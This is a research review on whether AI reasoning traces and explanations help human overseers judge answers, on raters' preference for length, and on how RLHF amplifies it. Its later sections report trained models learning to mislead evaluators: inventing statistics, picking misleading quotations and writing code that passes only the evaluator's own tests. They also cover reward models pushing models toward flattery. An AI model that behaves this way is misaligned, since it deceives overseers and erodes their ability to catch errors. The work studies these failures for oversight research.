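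The researchers wanted participants who could follow the reasoning but also needed it. People who can solve a problem may ignore the reasoning, and people who know nothing about the subject will find all of it equally hard to understand. High-school graduates fit because they had studied the basics but would struggle to solve problems this hard.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
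|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, showing people the trace raised their acceptance of right answers by 14.6 percentage points but did not raise their acceptance of wrong ones. Only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers, by 3.8 points, and it raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6. The trace figures don't fit the study's conclusion that both traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct.

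People accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones when shown arguments for and against than when shown the answer alone. The trace summary also improved both, but by less, although the paper reports that only the arguments for and against did so.

These results are too uncertain to show that traces help. The difference in acceptance rates between the trace and the bare answer has a margin of error of about 14 points for wrong answers and 13 for right ones. The trace could therefore have raised acceptance of wrong answers by nearly as much as it seems to have raised acceptance of right ones. Each d' has a margin of about 0.36, so 0.16 and 0.57 could reflect the same underlying ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. These margins assume that the roughly 100 judgments behind each rate are independent. The true margins are probably wider, because each person made eight judgments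 and one person's judgments tend to resemble each other.

Palod and colleagues also fitted statistical models that allow for differences between people and between problems. These models compare each group only with the group that saw arguments for and against. They don't compare people who saw the trace with people who saw only the answer, so they can't establish the effect of seeing the trace.

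### Two ways of counting misplaced trust

Some of the confusion comes from the study's main measure, false trust, which is easy to mistake for the false acceptance rate. False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, while the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that people accept, so the two can move in opposite directions. Out of 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, people who saw the one-sided explanation would accept 74 of the right answers and 58 of the wrong ones. Their false acceptance rate is 58%, and their false trust is 58 out of 132, or 43.9%. People who saw only the answer had a lower false acceptance rate (54.2%) but higher false trust (47.3%). The one-sided explanation led people to accept more wrong answers, but it increased acceptance of right answers by more, so the answers they accepted were slightly more likely to be right.

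False trust was highest for the bare answer. It was 43.6% for the trace summary, 41.9% for the trace and 40.9% for arguments for and against. These figures contradict Palod and colleagues' statement that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the bare answer. In a footnote, they acknowledge the high figure for the bare answer and suggest that participants knew too little to judge an answer without reasoning.

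False trust is useful to someone who will act on the accepted answers and wants to know how many of them are wrong. But it depends on how often the model is right, and it doesn't count right answers that people reject. An overseer who accepted one right answer and rejected 99 other right answers would have no false trust.

### When a trace seems to make sense

This study's best evidence that traces can mislead comes from splitting participants' verdicts by whether they said the reasoning helped them understand the AI's answer. Palod and colleagues report the results as percentages, but in enough detail to calculate the underlying counts.

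| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace helped | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) | 0.20 |
| Trace didn't help | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) | 0.82 |
| Arguments for and against helped | 53 of 73 (73%) | 30 of 66 (45%) | 0.72 |
| Arguments for and against didn't help | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 0.05 |

When a trace made sense to people, they accepted nearly every answer and could hardly tell right ones from wrong ones, but they were much more selective when it didn't. Slightly more than half of the traces people found unhelpful came with wrong answers. Traces may therefore have helped people partly because confusing reasoning put them off some of the wrong answers. If so, a model that learned to write equally clear traces for right and wrong answers would remove this clue. The one-sided explanations were clear whether or not the answer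 was right, and people who saw them accepted the most wrong answers.

However, people answered the question about helpfulness after giving their verdict, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its answer. The split therefore doesn't prove that a feeling of understanding made people accept wrong answers.

Another small study found that explanations can increase confidence much more than accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. When they also saw the model's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

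Hong and Roth's participants predicted what the model would say rather than judging whether it was right, so they weren't acting as overseers. But their comments show how an explanation can mislead someone. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. In such cases, some participants changed a correct prediction to an incorrect one.

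### Finding a mistake in the reasoning

Palod and colleagues' participants judged only the final answer, so their judgments don't show whether they noticed particular mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues planted mistakes in reasoning traces and asked people whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error". The traces covered 400 everyday moral situations, each with a picture and a short description, and ended with a verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable. Each situation had two versions, one whose verdict matched the label in an existing dataset and one with the opposite verdict. Each of the 800 participants saw one item.

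The researchers began with traces that two people had checked for errors. They left some unchanged and altered others by removing an important step, making the trace contradict itself, or adding a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description.

| Trace | People who reported an error | d' |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |
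| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |

People can often find mistakes when they understand the material and are asked to look. A reader can spot an invented detail by looking at the picture, and a contradiction by comparing two sentences. Most of Palod and colleagues' participants had no comparably easy way to find a mistake, since they would have had to check the algebra.

Missing steps were much harder to notice, because the reader has to work out what should have been there. Some participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to need stating, as people do with most everyday arguments. Park and colleagues found that missing steps were the most common error in untampered traces from six models. Missing steps could be a particular problem in trace summaries, which leave things out by design. A reader who notices a gap can't tell whether the step was missing from the original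 trace or only from the summary.

Errors that people missed barely reduced their agreement with the verdict or their trust. On a seven-point scale, agreement averaged 4.08 among people who missed a planted error, 4.21 among those who saw a clean trace, and 3.30 among those who reported an error. Trust was 3.12, 3.23 and 1.99, respectively. Finding an error may lower agreement, or people who disagree with a verdict may be quicker to say that the reasoning is flawed.

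The two versions of each verdict help to separate these possibilities:

| People who reported an error | Verdict matched the label | Verdict didn't match |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

Park and colleagues write that people often overlook flaws in the reasoning when they agree with the outcome. People did catch fewer errors when the verdict matched the label. But they also raised far fewer false alarms, and discrimination was no worse. For contradictions, d' was 1.88 when the verdict matched and 1.53 when it didn't, and the other two errors showed the same pattern. A verdict that seems wrong appears to make people readier to report an error, whether or not one is there, without making them better at finding it. (The 4% comes from only about 100 people, so the difference in d' may be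 due to chance.)

This matters most when a wrong answer looks plausible. An overseer who sees nothing wrong with the conclusion will be less inclined to report a problem with the steps. More suspicious overseers would catch more errors, but they would also reject sound reasoning more often.

Confident wording had a similar effect. The researchers wrote the traces in three tones, using words such as "might" for the hedged version and "definitely" for the confident one, and checked that these changes didn't affect the length. About half of people (50.4%) reported an error with hedged wording, compared with 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Agreement and trust hardly changed.

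Park and colleagues describe this as confident wording suppressing error detection. But the three percentages seem to include people who saw clean traces, since the average for flawed traces alone was about 58%. Confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as correct reports. To show that it makes people worse at finding errors, the researchers would need to report separate rates for clean and flawed traces in each tone and calculate d' from them.

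### Advice on real proposals

Many overseers have to judge work that has no answer key. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied one such case at MIT Solve, a platform that runs competitions for social entrepreneurs. There, 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 global health proposals were good enough to go to the next round. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, or that recommendation with a written rationale.

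The effect of the rationale depended on whether the criterion was objective, meaning that facts could settle it, or subjective, meaning that it required personal judgment. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on an objective criterion, screeners followed the recommendation about as often with a rationale as without one. On subjective criteria, they followed it 12 percentage points more often with a rationale. This suggests that a rationale has the most influence when the reader has little to check it against.

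Lane and colleagues also tracked screeners' mouse clicks. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale to read. Reading closely may have helped them find mistakes, or they may have read closely because they already doubted the recommendation.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper from the same project, reports on 3,002 screening decisions. Screeners made better decisions with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the recommendations came with rationales. Adding rationales made screeners follow the AI more often but did not further improve their decisions. If the AI's advice is good, following it more often should improve decisions.

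The newest version of the research seems less favorable to rationales. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), recommendations improved screeners' decisions only when they came without rationales. Screeners who saw rationales were especially likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, so they turned down more proposals that an independent panel of experts would have advanced. They also overrode bad advice less often.

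A panel's opinion is a weaker standard than an answer key, since experts can also undervalue an unusual idea. But Marusich and colleagues found a similar result in tasks with known answers. They had 320 people predict whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw the relevant facts and GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutrally worded explanation than when it gave none, but they were no more accurate. In an unplanned analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

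Telling participants after every decision whether they were right didn't prevent the extra reliance. More persuasive wording didn't increase it. Reliance fell back when the explanations were extremely persuasive, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. Marusich and colleagues had expected reliance to rise with each step from neutral to extremely persuasive explanations.

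Explanations may do more damage when they are meant to defend a falsehood. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Valdemar Danry and colleagues, who studied how 589 people responded to false AI verdicts with and without explanations. Deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest explanations or no explanation did. A deceptive explanation can use whatever sounds most convincing because it doesn't have to stick to the facts. This was also partly true of Palod and colleagues' one-sided explanations, which defended R1's wrong answers as well as its right ones.

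### Readers who can check and readers who can't

Reasoning seems most likely to help people who can check it, but being able to check it isn't the same as being an expert. In August 2026, Xuhai Xu and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* in which 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors diagnosed skin conditions from images. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6% when they saw only its diagnosis and by 21.1% when they also saw a language model's explanation. When the AI was right, the explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the diagnosis alone did. So for lay people, the explanation mainly made the AI more influential.

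The doctors were much better at resisting wrong explanations, but right ones didn't help them either. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the diagnosis alone, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. Digital Health Insights also reports that doctors who saw explanations were better at knowing when to be confident. This could help an overseer decide which cases to send to someone else, even if it doesn't improve the first verdict.

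Lay people found the explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, according to *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT IMES's summary of the study. This fits Park and colleagues' finding about missing steps. Vague explanations are hard to contradict because they give a reader little to compare with the picture.

The experts in Lane and colleagues' study were no more resistant to rationales than the other screeners. But the study counted people as experts if they worked for MIT Solve, funded it or reviewed proposals for it, which didn't require being able to verify the AI's arguments. On a subjective criterion such as originality, even an experienced reviewer may have no independent way to check a well-written rationale.

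Palod and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning can also help people who couldn't have found the answer themselves. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might be able to work it out with more time, or couldn't solve the problem.

| Correct judgments | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
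| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Trace summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the answer did best when they saw no reasoning, probably because they could compare the AI's answer with their own. Some of the percentages in that column seem to come from only about a dozen judgments, which is too few to conclude that the trace confused them. The other two columns are more reliable. Among people who couldn't solve the problem, those who saw only the answer were right slightly less than half the time, while those who saw the trace were right 58.9% of the time.

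Following a derivation is often easier than producing one, which makes this result less surprising. A high-school graduate might never think of the symmetry trick for an integral but still notice that a minus sign has disappeared. But lay people who read that a mole has an "irregular border" may not know what counts as irregular, or how much it matters. The difference between the two studies may therefore depend less on how much people knew than on whether they could check individual steps.

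Researchers could test this directly by measuring people's checking ability separately. They could show people single steps from other problems, ask which are valid, and see whether those who do better on this task gain more from full traces. They could also measure how well people solve the problems themselves. If checking ability is what matters, it should predict the gain in d' better than solving ability does.

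### Showing the case against the answer

Most of the explanations in these studies supported only one conclusion. For their most promising format, Palod and colleagues asked a model for reasons why R1's answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong, with up to 250 words for each. They compare this to peer review, in which reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and someone else makes the decision.

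People who saw arguments on both sides accepted 57.3% of answers, the same share as people who saw only the answer, but they accepted more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d') was 0.54, compared with 0.16 for the answer-only group, while their overall tendency to accept answers (c) was almost the same. If this result holds up, it is close to ideal, because the reasoning improved people's judgment without making them more trusting. The two-sided format could have up to twice as many words as the one-sided explanation, yet people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers. So a longer text isn't necessarily more persuasive if some of it argues against the answer.

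The evidence is better for some comparisons than for others:

- **Against the one-sided explanation.** The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided explanation, with a 95% interval from 1.11 to 2.70.
- **Against the bare answer.** People who saw both sides made more correct judgments, and the difference was significant in the statistical model. In a simple comparison of the two groups, the difference was 7.3 percentage points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0.
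- **Against the trace.** Overall accuracy was practically identical. People who saw both sides accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and neither difference was significant.

Palod and colleagues made twelve such comparisons of people's judgments, and only two were statistically significant. They don't report any correction for the number of tests, so one of the two could easily be a fluke.

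*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites earlier work on fact-checking in which people relied less on a model's wrong verdicts when they saw evidence both for and against a claim. This finding fits Koehler's account of explanation, since reading the opposite case should make people consider the alternative.

But the case against an answer is only informative if it is stronger for wrong answers than for right ones. In the integral problem, where R1 was right, the case against it mostly listed mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting to halve the result, and didn't identify any that R1 had made. If the model's objections to wrong answers were just as generic, they would lower acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. The higher d' suggests that those objections were sometimes more specific, or that people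 could tell which of the two cases was stronger.

Measures that reduce people's reliance on AI often have drawbacks, such as taking more time or being less pleasant to use. But the two-sided format wasn't unpopular. Participants said it helped them understand the AI's answer in 72.4% of cases, a rate between those for the trace and the one-sided explanation.

Palod and colleagues changed the length and the balance of the explanations together, so a follow-up experiment should make the one-sided and two-sided explanations equally long. It should also include a two-sided version with deliberately generic objections. If people did as well with generic objections as with specific ones, the benefit would come from being reminded that the answer could be wrong, and a one-line warning might work just as well.

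## Do raters reward length, and does training amplify it?

If raters slightly prefer long answers, models trained on their choices may learn to write longer ones. The models may also learn to write more wrong answers that sound right if raters often accept them.

### From ratings to training

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices.
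2. Developers train a *reward model* to predict the choices. It gives each answer a score, R, and training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices as well as possible.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to get higher scores.

The formula in the second step has the same form as the one in support theory, with e^R in place of support:

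P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / [e^R(A) + e^R(B)]

In the third step, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, to keep the trained model from producing strange text that happens to score well. Training then maximizes R − λD, where D measures how far the model has moved and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Raters don't see the answers in the third step, so they can't correct the reward model's mistakes there. This step can also turn a weak preference into a strong habit. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55.7% of the time. A reward model reproduces this rate if it scores the longer answer 0.23 higher. But the language model is trained to maximize the score, not to match the raters' percentages. If it starts out equally likely to write either answer, the optimal policy under the penalty writes the longer one with odds of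 e^(0.23/λ) to 1. Those odds are about 300 to 1 when λ is 0.04 and about 7 to 1 when λ is 0.12. Real training rarely reaches this optimum, but it pushes in the same direction.

The figures of 55.7%, 0.04 and 0.12 come from *A Long Way to Go*, in which Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) followed a preference for length through the whole process. They trained a small Llama model on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human raters' choices between answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions, with upvotes in place of ratings. RLCD contains conversations with two model-written replies, one meant to be good and the other bad.

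| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Raters in the WebGPT data slightly preferred longer answers, but the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. After training, the model's answers were more than twice as long as before. Raising λ from 0.04 to 0.12 reduced their average length from 230 tokens to 120.

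To calculate the last row, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training were of similar length. With the heavier penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and the share was 15%. The Stack answers were already close to the length limit, which probably explains why length contributed less there.

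Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the original in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the model trained with the learned reward. The win rates were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD. These similar results may mean that the learned reward added nothing but length, but AI judges made the comparisons and may favor length themselves. The length-only model's WebGPT answers also averaged 118 tokens, while the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Training for length must therefore have changed something else about the answers, perhaps by making them more descriptive.

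Reward models seem to rely on length partly because it is easy to learn. For most pairs of answers, they never became confident about which one people had preferred. They became confident mainly on pairs where the longer answer had won, and most of their confident mistakes were on pairs where it had lost. On WebGPT, removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often eliminated the reward model's correlation with length, but the model then predicted only 52.6% of choices, barely better than guessing. On Stack, the same change made the trained model's answers shorter than the original model's, and AI judges preferred them to answers from standard training in 57% of comparisons.

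### Programmers who preferred wrong answers

The WebGPT raters' slight preference for length could have been reasonable, since longer answers may contain more useful information. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow with the human answers that the site's users had accepted. ChatGPT's answers were longer, averaging 266 tokens against 214 for the human answers, but 52% of them contained errors and 77% contained redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material.

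Twelve programmers, mostly students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They could run the code and search the web, but couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT about it. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time.

The 77% figure is less striking than it seems because five of the eight ChatGPT answers in the study were wrong. If the programmers' preferences had nothing to do with correctness, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they chose would have been wrong. They made only about 20 such choices, so the difference is about three answers. Still, the result shows little sign that these programmers were more likely to prefer ChatGPT's answers when those answers were correct.

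They also failed to recognize wrong answers 39% of the time. Seven of the 12 said the answers had seemed correct because of their logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions. But Kabir and colleagues didn't vary length on its own. ChatGPT's answers were also more polite, formal and positive in tone, and the programmers rated the human answers as more concise and more useful. So the study is better evidence that fluent, textbook-like answers can hide errors than that people like long answers.

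### Correcting a leaderboard for length

Ratings also determine public rankings of models. On Chatbot Arena, users type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The ranking uses the same formula as a reward model, but scores each model instead of each answer. A model that writes long answers could rise in the ranking because voters like length.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's operators tried to remove this advantage. They added length and formatting to the regression that produces the scores. With length alone, it becomes:

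log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The regression estimates every model's strength and the effect of length, γ, from all the votes together. The corrected ranking uses only the strengths. LMSYS divided the difference in length by the combined length, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a large difference and 520 against 500 as a tiny one. It then put these differences on a common scale to compare length with formatting.

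Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, while those for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer longer by a typical margin would win about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models, almost the same as the figure for WebGPT.

The correction changed some rankings considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 15th when LMSYS corrected for length, and to 18th when it also corrected for formatting. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th with both corrections. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies a similar method to a leaderboard that uses an AI judge, and reports that the correction brought that ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's and made it harder for a model to gain by being wordy.

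Correcting a ranking for length doesn't necessarily make it fairer, because the regression may attribute some of a model's real quality to length. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

Raters' preference for length has persisted. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* repeated the analysis with newer models, including Grok-3 and Claude 3.7, and added emojis and emotional tone as variables. The coefficient for length was 0.238, almost unchanged. Scale's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another leaderboard based on people's votes, which also corrected for length and formatting in September 2025.

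### Lawyers and the longer document

Votes can't show whether people choose longer answers for their length or for what the extra text contains. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, came closer to separating the two explanations by reversing which of two documents was longer. Claude Opus 4.6 was told to write "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" legal documents, such as client emails and analyses of court filings. Practicing lawyers compared them in pairs and chose the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. But that document was almost always longer, so choosing by length alone would have picked it in 99.3% of comparisons.

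Twelve of the lawyers later returned to judge 300 pairs again. Yang and colleagues kept each excellent document but had the model rewrite the weaker one at greater length. For example, a weaker document that had been 300 words shorter than the excellent one became about 300 words longer than it.

| Excellent document preferred | Excellent was longer | Excellent was shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Against intermediate (180 pairs) | 74.4% | 42.8% |
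| Against good (120 pairs) | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All pairs | 70.3% | 43.7% |

If the lawyers had cared only about the original difference in quality, the overall figure would have stayed at about 70%. If they had cared only about length, it would have fallen to about 30%. To estimate the share of each, suppose that quality adds Q percentage points to an even 50% and that length adds or subtracts L:

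50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives an L of 13.3 and a Q of 7.0, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the excellent documents' original advantage. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 43% to 94%.

This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. A longer document may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting may have improved the weaker documents in other ways. The lawyers also judged which document was better, not whether its legal claims were correct. Still, they were experienced and could follow the material, and they usually chose the document that the model had written to a lower standard once it was the longer of the two.

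Comparing answers side by side may make length more influential. In the original judgments, the lawyers' choices did not clearly depend on how much longer one document was, so they may have noticed mainly which one was longer. The lawyers also scored some documents one at a time against a checklist of legal points, and those scores put the higher-level document ahead only 54.2% of the time. Since that document was nearly always longer, the checklist scores must have favored length much less than the comparisons did, though they may also have been a poor measure of quality. An effect of side-by-side comparison would also fit the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang, in which each participant saw reasoning of only one length and longer reasoning made almost no difference.

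### Do newer reward models still favor length?

Length is only a weak signal in the preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyzes. The replies people chose averaged 956 characters, and those they rejected averaged 940. Small imbalances can still matter. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that adding biased examples amounting to less than 1% of the data created a significant bias towards certain formats.

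Newer reward models tend to score longer answers higher, but they don't simply choose the longest. *PIKA* (2025) tested one on 5,000 prompts with five replies each. The longest reply got the highest score for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected if length were irrelevant. The correlation between length and reward was 0.31, much lower than the 0.72 for WebGPT, although Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation among answers to the same question and *PIKA* measured it across all prompts.

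Some newer reward models have the opposite bias and prefer shorter answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise right answer (171) and a wordy version of the right answer (477). A reward model that ignored length would choose the right answer over the wrong one equally often whether the right answer was concise or wordy.

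None of the five did. An older model, based on DeBERTa, usually chose the right answer when it was wordy but performed at chance when it was concise. Several newer models did worse when the right answer was wordy, so they sometimes gave a higher score to a shorter, wrong answer. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

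Their remedy changes the reward model's internal state, the list of numbers from which it calculates the score. They average this state separately over wordy and concise correct answers, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction that represents wordiness. Removing that direction from the state before the model calculates its score reduced both kinds of bias and didn't make the models less accurate.

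Other corrections have had worse side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues on two methods that reduced the link between reward and length. Both lowered overall accuracy in predicting people's preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which people wanted the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* also argues that correcting one bias can push training towards others. A model that can no longer increase its reward by writing more may do so by flattering the user.

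This makes average length an incomplete measure of progress. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favored jargon and vague statements considerably more than people did. Vague text can be short, and earlier studies suggest that readers find it hard to contradict. A better test of length bias uses cases where favoring the longer answer gives the wrong prediction. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds such a test from Chatbot Arena votes, keeping only pairs in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length will fail this test even if it predicts most ordinary votes well.

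### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Longer answers after training would be harmless if people could still tell which ones were right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes this harder. They had people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, without telling them which version had produced each answer.

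In the reading task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which option was right. They could consult the passage, but it was too long to read in that time. In the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had 10 minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote.

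Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments in the same task and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for their problem and used no human ratings. This reward was meant to imitate the simple tests that people write.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
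|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong judgments before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong judgments after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but people approved their answers more often. The false acceptance rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so both rates are based on the same questions.

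With the task-specific reward, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which means they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Greater willingness to say "correct" can't fully explain this, since accepting every answer would have made them wrong only about half the time. Readers hadn't become careless either, since they used the full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

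Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers, and tested them on 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Those models became more accurate, and false acceptance rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than RLHF in general, made wrong answers more convincing.

### Could the model have learned to be right?

In a 2026 critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the training set-up all but forced the reading model to mislead. They inspected the code and found that the reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but never the story. The reward models could therefore reward an argument only for sounding plausible, because they couldn't check it against the story.

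The model in training usually couldn't work out the answer either, because the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When they repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, in effect guessing and then defending the guess.

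They then reran one of the three settings, reading with the general reward, with four changes. Both models saw the whole story. Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2, an older model that couldn't process texts that long. The model gave its reasoning before its answer instead of after it, and the reward model received more detailed instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%.

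It isn't clear which change made the difference. When Chandna and colleagues hid the full story again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Access to the story therefore seems to explain most of the gain in accuracy. The newer model or the new instructions must also have helped stop the decline, though the critique attributes the decline entirely to the missing information.

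Wen and colleagues reply that they built the flaws into the reward models on purpose. They argue that a reward model without the story is a realistic stand-in for people who don't have time to check a long article. They also say the misleading behavior was unintended, because they never told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded deception itself. Chandna and colleagues answer that Wen and colleagues' paper doesn't mention these restrictions on the reward models, and that developers of real systems would treat them as serious bugs.

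Both sides are partly right. Raters often judge work that they can't fully check, and reward models learn from those judgments. But the readers in the experiment could search the passage for a quotation, which the reward models couldn't do. A rater's lack of time also doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model answering the question.

### What the dispute leaves standing

The critique is about how the model came to write misleading arguments, not whether people believed them, and readers did accept many more wrong answers after training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate when its reward depends only on plausibility. But it is weak evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training, and Chandna and colleagues think the reported effects are probably much too large.

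They didn't repeat the human study in their rerun, so they showed that the repaired model was right more often, but not that its remaining wrong answers were easier to catch. A model could improve from 49% to 72% and still give wrong answers that are more persuasive than before. Testing this would require showing people wrong answers from both the original and repaired models to the same questions.

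The programming result is also unresolved. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, which may have encouraged the model to write complicated programs to cover whatever was missing. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain a programming model, so nobody has shown how much this mattered.

Even if the results hold up, they aren't mainly about length. The code limited programs to 384 tokens, and the trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read because they were more tangled and had fewer separate functions. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set.

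In the reading task, Wen and colleagues found that the trained model was better at inventing evidence, choosing misleading quotations and arguing consistently for one option, and that it made subtler errors in causal reasoning. For a question about open-access journals, it made up economic statistics, and a reader accepted the wrong answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The original model's arguments more often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, which made them easier to reject. The experiment didn't hold length constant, so longer arguments may have contributed, but the model could have made up a statistic even under a strict word limit.

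## Are AI judges swayed in the same way?

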